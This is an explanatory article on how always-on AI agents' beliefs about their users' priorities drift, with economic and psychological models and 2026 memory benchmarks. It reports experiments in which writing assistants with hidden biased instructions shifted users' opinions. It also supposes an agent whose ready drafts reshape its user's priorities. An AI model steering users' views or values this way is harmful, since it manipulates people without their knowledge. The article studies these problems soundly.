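# How an always-on AI agent's model of its user's priorities drifts, and how to correct it

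## How does an always-on agent form a picture of what its user wants?

An always-on agent is an AI agent that wakes on events or timers, acts without a fresh request and carries memory from one run to the next. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it picks much of its own work. To pick well, it needs some idea of what its user cares about, such as which of two projects should get the night's research, whose email can wait, or whether last spring's side business still matters. The agent's *user model* is whatever it believes about its user's priorities, whether stored as text notes, records or probabilities. A *priority* is the relative importance a person gives to competing projects, people or demands at a given time.

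An always-on agent has trouble modeling what its user wants mostly because people's priorities change and they seldom say so. An agent that runs for months may well run through several of these changes. Its model of the user can go wrong in three ways. The model can fall out of date when the user changes. Evidence that the agent itself produced can seem to confirm the model. Or the agent's work can change the user until the model fits.

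### Wake, act, write, sleep

An always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, William Hu explains in *Building always-on agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers. The name describes how the product feels to its user. An event, such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program, wakes the agent and starts what Hu calls a run, in which the agent receives the event, completes the task and saves information about what happened. The run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent then goes back to sleep, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

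An always-on agent runs its language model in the same loop as any other agent. According to Hu, it differs in the five parts built around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a durable list where every source writes its events and a worker program picks them up, so that two events arriving together do not start competing runs and a crash does not lose an event. Hu attributes the recent revival of such agents to lower prices and to better judgement in the newest models, including about what users intend and when to check in with them. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. The saving on typical workloads was 40%.

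Memory is the part of an always-on agent that matters most for its model of the user. According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation for developers whose agents persist for days, weeks or months, stored state, database records and schedules survive the agent's sleep, but variables held only in working memory do not. If the agent notices something about its user on Tuesday and doesn't save it, on Wednesday it has to work it out again or do without. The agent also has to choose what to save before it knows what later runs will need, which Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats as the central problem of memory design. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with a process it calls "dreaming", which reorganises the stored memory and corrects mistakes in it.

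The agent therefore starts each run by reading mostly its own earlier conclusions. A note such as "user is focused on the grant application" carries a belief into the next run, but not the date of the belief or the evidence behind it, unless a designer made the memory keep them.

### What a dot learns about its owner

OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. When nobody has given it a task, a dot looks for ways to help. During this "proactive research", it can read the owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, adds that dots run scheduled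 checks between conversations. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and "learns how you like to work". OpenAI's post of 2 December, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that dots "learn what matters to you". The Japanese launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that a dot picks up its owner's preferences, way of thinking and expected quality of work as the two work together, and that it learns continuously from feedback.

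An always-on agent starts from a memory that is already broad. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of this memory, in 2024, recorded things mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Since 2025, a background process, also called dreaming, has drawn conclusions from many conversations at once without being asked. These conclusions include what OpenAI calls "implicit preferences", which the user never stated as preferences.

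For some jobs, a dot needs to know very little about what its user wants. Almost anyone would want to hear that their internet bill has gone up, which is one of OpenAI's examples. In another, the dot helps launch a side business and then keeps looking for leads as the business grows. To do that job, the dot has to assume the business still matters to its owner, and it needs some basis for that assumption.

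### One day of work as evidence

An always-on agent can learn what its user wants by watching how they use their computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as passive observation, in which the system processes records of a person's computer use, infers behaviours and preferences from them, and refines its conclusions as new observations come in. The approach is appealing partly because people often cannot put their needs and motives into words, even when asked.

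The standard account of how a belief should respond to an observation is Bayes' rule. Write A for "project A is the user's priority" and e for what the agent saw today. Then

P(A | e) = P(e | A) × P(A) / P(e)

In words: take the belief held before the observation, multiply it by how strongly that belief predicted the observation, and divide by how likely the observation was overall. With only two possibilities, A and B, odds are easier to handle:

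odds of A after = odds of A before × P(e | A) / P(e | B)

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, is the whole contribution of the evidence.

Dana, a hypothetical user, has two projects, A and B. Each day, her visible work is on her current priority with probability 0.8 and on the other project with probability 0.2. A day of work on A therefore multiplies the agent's odds that A is her priority by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a day on B divides them by 4. An agent that starts with even odds is 80% confident in A after one day on A, 94% after two and above 98% after three.

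### Why behaviour is weak evidence of priority

Dana works on the project she cares about less on one day in five, which can happen because of deadlines, habit, other people's demands or avoidance. Suppose her priority determines what she works on 60% of the time, and outside pressure, equally likely to favour either project, determines the rest. She then works on the project she cares about more on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of days. If her priority determined only 20% of her days, that share would be 0.6, and observing one day would shift the agent's odds about which project she prefers by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. The 20% figure may be more accurate for someone whose calendar is mostly controlled by other people.

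The pressures also last for days at a time. Say A has a funding deadline and Dana spends ten straight days on it. An agent that treats each day as separate evidence multiplies its odds by 4 ten times and ends up about a million to one in favour of A. But all ten days have the same cause. If the deadline would have made Dana work on A whatever she cared about, the correct multiplier for all ten days together is 1, and the agent has learned nothing about her priorities.

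Avoidance is worse because it can reverse what the evidence means. When Dana tidies A's files because she dreads starting on B, her work on A is a sign of how much B weighs on her. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone juggling administrative tasks, who looks overcommitted if they have also been volunteering for extra duties in their lab, but looks to be engaged in "productive procrastination" if they have a pile of unfinished high-priority work.

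Zhao and colleagues built their system around that difference. They use Kleinberg and colleagues' term "inversion problem" for AI that models what people do but not the mental state behind it. Their remedy, the behaviour lattice, is built in layers. A language model first turns a session of raw data, such as a chat thread or a day of computer use, into factual observations. A reasoning model then looks for groups of observations that recur or conflict, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group, with links to the evidence. Each further layer is built from the insights in the one below. One observation can feed several insights, so the administrative tasks can support two different explanations until other evidence favours one.

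In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the lattice's insights averaged 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the method of Shaikh and colleagues, and 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth did not reduce accuracy, though the lattice's average accuracy was lower. They also had an agent, Dawn, watch 12 people's computer use for at least four days each and then propose actions. Across 140 ratings, the actions that drew on insights met people's underlying needs significantly better and were no less useful immediately. The trial was small, but its result is encouraging about an agent's ability to infer motives. Four days is a short time for priorities to change, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the system would notice if they did.

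### Sixty days on A, then a switch

Interpreting each day more accurately would not be enough anyway. Suppose the agent knows the 0.8 exactly and interprets every day correctly, but assumes that Dana's priority never changes.

Dana's priority is A for 60 days. Her visible work falls on A on about 48 of those days and on B on about 12. Each A day multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4 and each B day divides them by 4, so the odds reach 4³⁶, or roughly 5 × 10²¹ to one. Dana then switches to B, and her work falls on B eight days in ten. The odds now fall by an average of 0.6 factors of 4 a day, the same rate at which they rose, so they take another 60 days to return to even.

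Counting the days gives the same answer. By day 120 the agent has seen about 60 days on A and 60 on B, so a learner that ignores their order must treat the two as equally likely. The date when this happens varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15 days, and the agent needs a few more days before it favours B with any confidence. Thirty days after the switch, although Dana has spent about 24 of those days on B, the agent still puts the odds that her priority is A at about 69 billion to one. A new colleague who met Dana on the day she switched would probably recognise B as her priority within about a week.

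The delay grows with the agent's record, so after a year on A, the agent needs about another year to register a change. Sharper evidence does not shorten the delay. If Dana's work matched her priority 95% of the time, the odds would climb faster for 60 days and then fall faster for 60 days, reaching even on the same date. The delay comes from assuming that priorities stay fixed, which makes the agent give a day from four months ago the same weight as yesterday.

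An agent that keeps text notes doesn't do this calculation. It might drop its belief in A after one clear remark from Dana, or keep it for as long as the note survives. The calculation serves as a reference point because it gives the lag of a learner that handles all the evidence correctly and is wrong only about whether people change.

### Four terms for what goes wrong

*Staleness* means that a user model was once right but has not been updated to reflect a change in the user. For example, Dana moved to B a month ago, but the agent still spends its nights working on A. Existing products already have this problem. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier proactive feature, warned that users might get tips for a project they had already completed. OpenAI also gives the example of ChatGPT recommending takeaway food in Singapore to someone who has flown home. ChatGPT's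 newer memory rewrites "going to Singapore in July" as a past trip once July is over. It can use the date to make that correction because a trip has an end date, but Dana's interest in A had no end date.

*Self-reinforcement* happens when acting on a belief produces evidence that appears to support it. For example, the agent drafts a report for A every night, Dana spends the morning correcting it, and the agent records another morning of work on A.

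*Induced change* is a change in the user's own priorities caused by the agent's actions. Because the agent always has drafts of A ready and never starts B, Dana comes to care about A more than she otherwise would have. The user model ends up accurate, so a test of its accuracy would show no error.

A user model is *entrenched* when ordinary contrary evidence no longer changes it. After the first 60 days, a full week of work on B lowers the agent's odds from 4³⁶ to 4²⁹, and the agent continues with A exactly as before. A model made of text can also become entrenched in another way. Once the agent has noted that Dana turns to B when she is avoiding A, every day she spends on B fits that explanation. A system that infers motives is more prone to this than one that only counts days, because it can explain a day in more ways.

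### What "unsupervised" means here

People supervise these agents to some extent. Riley reported that a dot's actions must first pass an automatic review if they could involve a user's accounts or share information, and that a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) described a new activity view where users can watch, stop or redirect background tasks. These checks all apply to what the agent does. Dana can check a draft for A and find out whether it is good, but she has nothing to check when the agent never starts the work on B.

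OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a summary of what its memory holds about them, which they can correct or add to. The summary covers only the highlights, and OpenAI admits that users cannot see all of the profile, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. OpenAI also evaluates whether its memory carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. Those evaluations measure the memory system in general, so Dana could not tell from a good score whether her own agent has noticed that she moved to B.

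"Unsupervised" here means that the user sees the results but nobody checks the user model. Good results make checking feel unnecessary. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of proactive agents, set up a dot with a few taps, gave it no further input, and began to receive notifications that Ortiz found amazing. Ortiz could judge those notifications but couldn't tell from them whether a better-informed agent would have sent different ones.

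## How and why do people's priorities change?

Dana worked mostly on project A all spring and has worked mostly on B since June. Her circumstances may have changed, for example because A's funder froze the budget. Her beliefs may have changed, for example if she still wants a promotion but no longer thinks A will get her one. Or she may have stopped caring about the promotion, which is a change in her values. Any of these changes would move her priority to B and produce the same work log.

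### One log, three explanations

A small model separates the three. Let the pull of a project be v × p − c, where v is how much Dana values the goal it serves, p is how far she believes a week's work on it advances that goal, and c is the time, money and trouble that week takes. Say A starts with v = 10, p = 0.5 and c = 2, which gives a pull of 3, while B's pull is 2. A's pull falls to 1, below B's, if the work becomes more burdensome (c = 4), if she believes it advances the goal less (p = 0.3), or if she comes to value the goal less (v = 6).

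The agent's response should depend on why Dana now prefers B to A. If the cost of A rose, she will probably return to it when the freeze ends, so the agent should keep its record of A and watch the budget. If her belief changed, one new fact could change it back. If she values the promotion less, every other project that serves it also matters less to her, including those she hasn't dropped yet. An agent that records only "user now prefers B" can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

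### The case for stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that people's tastes hardly ever change. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to keep looking for a changed price or income rather than give up and conclude that tastes had changed.

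In Stigler and Becker's account, people want basic things such as music appreciation or social distinction, which they produce for themselves from goods, time, skill and knowledge. Each has a "shadow price", the full cost of producing one more unit, which can change even when shop prices don't. Someone who listens to a lot of music often comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to skill: listening builds it, so an hour of music yields more appreciation, and the person consumes more because the shadow price of appreciation has fallen. With heroin, each use raises the shadow price of later euphoria, and a user whose demand barely responds to that price ends up taking more of the drug and getting less euphoria from it. Advertising changes what consumers believe a product will do for them, rightly or wrongly.

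Their treatment of habit bears directly on work logs. Looking for a better option costs something, so people search, settle on an answer and repeat it for a while. Suppose a consumer pays a price P for each purchase, a search costs C, and the price creeps up by a fraction δ with every purchase since the last search. The cheapest number of purchases between searches is then about

r = √(2C / (δP))

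If a search costs half as much as the item and the price rises by 1% with each purchase, the consumer should search again every ten purchases. Dana likewise reviews her commitments only now and then, so she may keep working on A for some time after it stops being her best option. Her log can therefore fail to reflect her current reasons, even if the agent reads it perfectly.

Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. But it can explain almost anything, because an economist who finds no changed price can always suppose a hidden one, such as a change in skill. The small model has the same weakness. Because v and p appear only multiplied together, the agent can't tell from Dana's work on A alone which of them fell. It would have to look at other projects that serve the same goal.

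### Preferences that form along the way

Economists who treat preferences as *endogenous* think that v itself responds to what people do, own and see around them. Psychologists who call preferences *constructed* go further and think that people often have no settled ranking until they have to choose, and that how the choice comes up affects the ranking they form.

Owning something seems to make people value it more. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes an experiment in which people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Prices or incomes can't easily explain that gap. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants made a long series of choices among a limited set of items. The researchers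 predicted later choices best by assuming that each decision raised the value of the chosen item and lowered that of the rejected one.

If tastes are stable, what the agent learned about Dana's values in the spring still holds, and it should revise only its estimates of her costs and beliefs. If preferences are endogenous, months on B may have changed what she values, and the agent's own help could have contributed. If preferences are constructed, part of what the agent recorded as her priority was her response to the options she had one morning, with no deeper ranking behind it.

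The agent doesn't have to settle this dispute. It can reasonably start by assuming that Dana's values haven't changed, because it can test that assumption. If she stays with B after the budget freeze ends, a change in her values becomes more likely.

### People expect to change less than they do

An agent could ask Dana for a forecast if people could predict how they will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. It asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. It then compared, for example, what 30-year-olds expected of their thirties with what 40-year-olds remembered of theirs.

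The younger group expected to change less than the older group remembered changing. This gap appeared for personality, for preferences such as favourite food and best friend, and for the importance of ten basic values such as success and security. Of these, the values are closest to priorities. The gap in values was wider among younger people, but it also appeared in people over 50. In a smaller experiment, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 for a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

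Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves and had no data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer in a separate American survey, which had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements agreed at 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. The French participants' current and remembered personalities agreed at 0.51, and their current and predicted personalities at 0.65. By this comparison, the French participants remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, the comparison covers only personality, and it is between different people who answered different questionnaires.

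The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which Berreby relayed in Big Think. People can be sure they will change without knowing which of their preferences will. If each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for each, even though one or two will probably change. This weakens the result for individual preferences, but it doesn't apply to a follow-up in which Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the gap again.

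### Projecting today's mood

Ten years is a long time for an agent that has been running since spring, but Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar error over much shorter periods. Under *projection bias*, people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change and underestimate how far. In the simplest version,

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is the actual value of an experience c to the person in a future state s, and s′ is their current state. The number α ranges from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who expects to feel exactly as they do today.

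They illustrate the bias with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy one:

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices people make when their current and future hunger match, 78% and 26%, as their true tastes. Hungry people choosing for when they will be full are off by 16 of the 52 percentage points between those figures, and full people choosing for when they will be hungry are off by 22. That puts α at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, even for a feeling as familiar as hunger. People also underestimate how much they adapt over time. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), non-patients rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated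 it at 0.56.

The bias also leads people to buy too many durable goods, because they overvalue a thing on days when they feel keen on it, and buying is easier than reversing the purchase. Standing instructions to an agent probably work the same way. Dana can order nightly research on A one morning when she feels enthusiastic about it, and she may never feel an equally strong urge to cancel it.

### Does choosing A make Dana want A?

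Psychologists have studied this question since 1956 with the free-choice experiment. A participant ranks some items, chooses between two that ranked close together, and then ranks them all again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, and for fifty years most researchers concluded that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that the rankings of chosen and rejected items would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Rankings are noisy, and a choice gives more information about what the person already liked. Suppose a child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then picks the apple over the banana. Three of the six possible true orders put apple above banana, and in two of those three, cherry also beats banana. The child should therefore pick banana over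 cherry only about a third of the time, even if their preferences stay the same. An earlier experiment had found a rate of 37% among four-year-olds, which was interpreted as a change in preferences because the expected rate was 50%.

Chen and Risen then had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came before the second ranking, and by 1.75 places when it came too late to affect either ranking. In a second experiment, with 100 people, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen published with the experiments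 is incorrect as stated, though the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

Choosing still has some real effect on preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Johansson et al. (2013) reached the same conclusion using choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters mislead people about which option they picked. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, the shift is largest when the choice is difficult, for instance because the options are close in value. Choosing is therefore most likely to affect Dana's priorities when she cares about A and B almost equally, although a career project is a much bigger choice than an art print.

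### What the agent has ready

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people and compared having to opt out with having to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Results varied widely, with ten of the 58 data sets showing no significant effect and two showing lower uptake. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

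A fresh draft for A every morning resembles a default in two ways, though it isn't strictly one. Dana may take it as the agent's advice about what matters, and it makes A the work already under way. Jachimowicz and colleagues measured what people chose, which may differ from what they wanted. Their result is a good reason to expect Dana's log to shift towards A, but it doesn't show whether her values shift too.

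Experiments on AI writing assistants address that question more directly, because the researchers asked people for their views afterwards. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, running on the language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. Their answers in a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong to see what effect such a model could have.

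*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-written arguments did, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. One explanation is that people had in effect written the biased view themselves. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), this can happen when writers stop searching their memory for ideas and start judging and elaborating on the ones the AI offers.

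People also leave much of what AI writes for them unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs stating their political opinions and could edit the text until it was right. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of those were minor. These experiments all concern opinions on public questions and short pieces of writing. Months of AI-written drafts about a person's own work might have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if people hold firmer views about their own projects.

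### Wanting what is within reach

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that adjust to what is available, as when the fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster meant an adjustment that happens without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with what one has. An agent whose drafts make A the easy option can cause the same adjustment, and Dana may come to want B less without having learned anything against it.

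Stigler and Becker would say that the agent had made A easier without changing Dana's tastes. The agent could test this by no longer drafting for A, but the result would be ambiguous. If Dana goes back to B, her tastes may never have changed, or they may have adapted and then adapted back. Elster thought such preferences tend to reverse when the options change back. If she stays with A, she may have become good at it or come to value it for itself. Whether the agent should serve a want that it helped to create is a separate, ethical question.

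### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Priorities change on different timescales, so no single rate of forgetting suits them all. New circumstances can shift a priority overnight, between one run of the agent and the next. Changes that come from skill, habit or adaptation usually take months. Others recur every year, like a lecturer's teaching term or an accountant's tax season, and an agent that deletes one priority whenever another takes over will have to relearn the first each time. It would do better to record when, and under what conditions, each priority held.

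Dana can report a sudden change in one sentence, if she thinks to tell the agent. She knows when a seasonal change will come, but in January she will probably underestimate how different she will feel in July. A gradual change may have no specific date, and she may sincerely tell the agent that nothing has changed. The participants in Quoidbach and colleagues' study seem to have judged past change more accurately than future change, at least for personality. The agent might therefore learn more by asking Dana how this month differs from last spring than by asking what she will want in the autumn.

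## Do today's agents notice when a priority has changed?

Dana may never say that B has replaced A as her priority. She may only mention, while asking for help with something else, that she has booked a hall for B's launch. Agents often fail to infer the change from a remark like this. In benchmarks published in 2026, language models often kept treating an old belief about a user as current after a later remark had overturned it, and adding a memory system often made little difference.

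An agent can fail at any of four stages. It may never store the new evidence. It may store the evidence but not retrieve it when choosing what to do. It may retrieve the evidence along with the old memory but not judge the old memory outdated. Or it may judge the old memory outdated and act on it anyway. The right fix depends on the stage, since a better search of the agent's memory would only fix a failure to retrieve.

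### Remarks that overturn an old memory

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *STALE* in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without explicitly contradicting it. They call this an implicit conflict. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed each one. The two remarks appear in a history of 50 chat sessions, which is about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The other 48 sessions are unrelated to either remark.

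In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the later remark concerns a different fact, and the assistant has to work out how it affects the earlier one. A user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. Neither remark links the leg to the commute, but an assistant planning next week's travel should no longer suggest the bike. Similarly, if Dana mentioned that her employer had moved her to another department, the agent would have to work out that A no longer serves any purpose.

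Chao and colleagues then ask each model three kinds of question. The direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The false-premise question assumes the old belief is still true, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The ordinary request is for a commute plan and mentions neither cycling nor the leg, so the model has to apply the change unprompted.

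An always-on agent mostly receives ordinary requests, or none at all. It may also create false premises for itself. If it schedules a task such as "continue the research for A", every run is based on the premise that A is still important.

### Noticing when asked, forgetting when not

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. These are the percentages of correct answers for it and some of the other systems:

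| System | Direct: same fact | Direct: consequence | Request: same fact | Request: consequence | False premise: same fact | False premise: consequence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 17.8 |
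| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.5% of direct questions right, 63% of ordinary requests and only 22% of false-premise questions, averaged over both kinds of conflict. Chao and colleagues attached five existing memory systems to GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem, which stores and retrieves extracts from past chats, beat the model reading the history by itself. Their own prototype, which checks old memories whenever new evidence arrives, reached 68%.

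The false-premise scores probably make agents look worse than they are. If Dana herself asked for more work on A because it was her priority, her request would give an agent some reason to believe that it was. Chao and colleagues avoid this by wording the question as a third party's, but a model trained to help users may not distinguish that from a request by the user. This doesn't excuse errors on a scheduled task, because nobody has restated the premise since the agent set up the task.

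The scores for ordinary requests are also slightly too low. A smaller Gemini model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. On ordinary requests, its only disagreements were rejections of answers that people had accepted, 7 out of 42. It also marked answers as wrong when they were too vague to show which belief the tested model had used.

Stronger models have come out since Chao and colleagues ran these tests, so the 55.2% figure applies to models available in early 2026. A later benchmark that includes the newer GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a better model doesn't help much if its memory system never gives it the evidence.

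### Evidence that never reaches the decision

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies users' preferences about how an agent assists them, such as how much detail to give, when to act without asking and whether to make contact unprompted. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users whose personalities come from renamed characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user has 14 preferences, each set separately for work and personal life. An agent assists each user in 99 sessions over four months and learns the preferences only from the user's reactions.

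Five of each user's settings change along the way. In each case something the agent did has a bad consequence, and the user wants it done differently afterwards. Li and colleagues wrote these five sessions in advance so that every agent experienced the same changes. They then tested which setting the agent would choose, and averaged the results over four language models:

| Memory | Correct at the end (%) | Correct both before and after a change (%) |
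|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 11.2 |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 10.8 |
| Notes file | 59.2 | 25.4 |
| Agent told the right setting | 99.0 | 98.3 |

Simple retrieval, Mem0 and MemOS all search a store for entries that resemble the user's current message. None of them did meaningfully better at the end than an agent with no memory. The notes file did better, probably because the agent reads all of it every time, but it still scored only 25.4% on changed preferences. Picking settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time, and so right both before and after a change about 20% of the time, if the changed preferences had a typical number of options. An agent without memory does worse than that because it tends to choose the same default both times, and the same choice can't be right both before and after the change.

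To find out why retrieval failed, Li and colleagues checked what information the models had when they chose. The three retrieval systems had supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases. Mostly they returned the subject matter of past sessions, such as who was involved and which tasks the agent did. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. All the systems had stored the objection, but simple retrieval returned the reminder without it, and the agent then chose frequent unprompted contact.

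The notes file supplied a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases. The agent reads the whole file, so in the other 51 the preference was either never saved or lost in a later rewrite. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, agents with the notes file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. The agents with notes did worse because they applied preferences from one setting to the other. If Dana wants brisk summaries at work, such an agent might also send her brisk summaries about her mother's health.

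Similarity search has another problem for an always-on agent. When the agent starts work on its own initiative, it will most likely use its own plan as the search query. A plan to continue A will match old notes about A, but it has few words in common with Dana's remark about the hall for B's launch, so the search may well miss that remark.

### One user's changing tastes

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 constructed users. The agent gets records of browsing, searches, orders and reviews, as well as conversations. About a fifth of the records are misleading, such as an order placed for somebody else. Each user's preferences change about 48 times on average. Three quarters of those changes add a new preference, so the benchmark tests learning new preferences more than abandoning old ones.

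The researchers compared two kinds of memory. In one, the model rewrites a summary of the user's preferences whenever new records arrive and is told to correct anything they contradict. In the other, the system keeps the records unchanged and retrieves the eight passages most similar to the current request.

One user, a 26-year-old woman, gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes in March, took to durian in the summer and stopped eating pork late in the year. The rewritten summary reflected all three changes. When she asked for a bowl of Cantonese sweet soup in September, the closest match from retrieval was a four-year-old order for spicy Sichuan food. Retrieval also returned a recent note about durian, so the agent relying on it ordered a durian soup, but from a shop rated 4.0. She had long wanted deliveries only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. The other agent had that rule in its rewritten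 summary and chose a shop rated 5.0.

The agent failed this task because it missed a preference that hadn't changed. Nothing in her request resembled the rule about ratings, so the search didn't find it. A search can miss priorities in the same way, because they affect many requests that don't mention them.

The rewritten summary had a much smaller advantage across all 56 users. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 45.4% of tasks with the summary and 43.0% with retrieval, compared with 50.3% when it could read the entire history. It was also less consistent with the summary, succeeding on all four attempts at 25.9% of tasks, compared with 29.9% with retrieval. An agent can lose or distort information each time it rewrites the summary, and it then relies on the faulty version.

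### Old and new memories side by side

Agents often fail even when they find the new evidence. Chao and colleagues traced what LightMem did with the *STALE* scenarios. When they asked a direct question, the 20 memories it retrieved included the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the model still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those cases. For ordinary requests, it failed 78.6% of the time despite having the new evidence. The old memory ranked first in 88.2% of cases for direct questions.

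LightMem could have resolved this conflict earlier. When new evidence arrives, it looks up the three most closely related memories and decides whether to update them. The outdated memory was among those three in 60.5% of cases, but the system updated it in only 3.3% of them. Both memories therefore usually remained, and the model had to choose between them later.

Models that read the full history may also fail to connect a new remark to the information it makes outdated until someone asks a question. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text, in two Qwen models. While processing the session with the new remark, the models gave little more attention to the outdated session than to an unrelated one beside it. Once asked a question, they gave clear attention to both the outdated session and the new one. Attention is only a rough guide to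 how a model reaches its answer, but this pattern would explain why the wording of the question matters so much.

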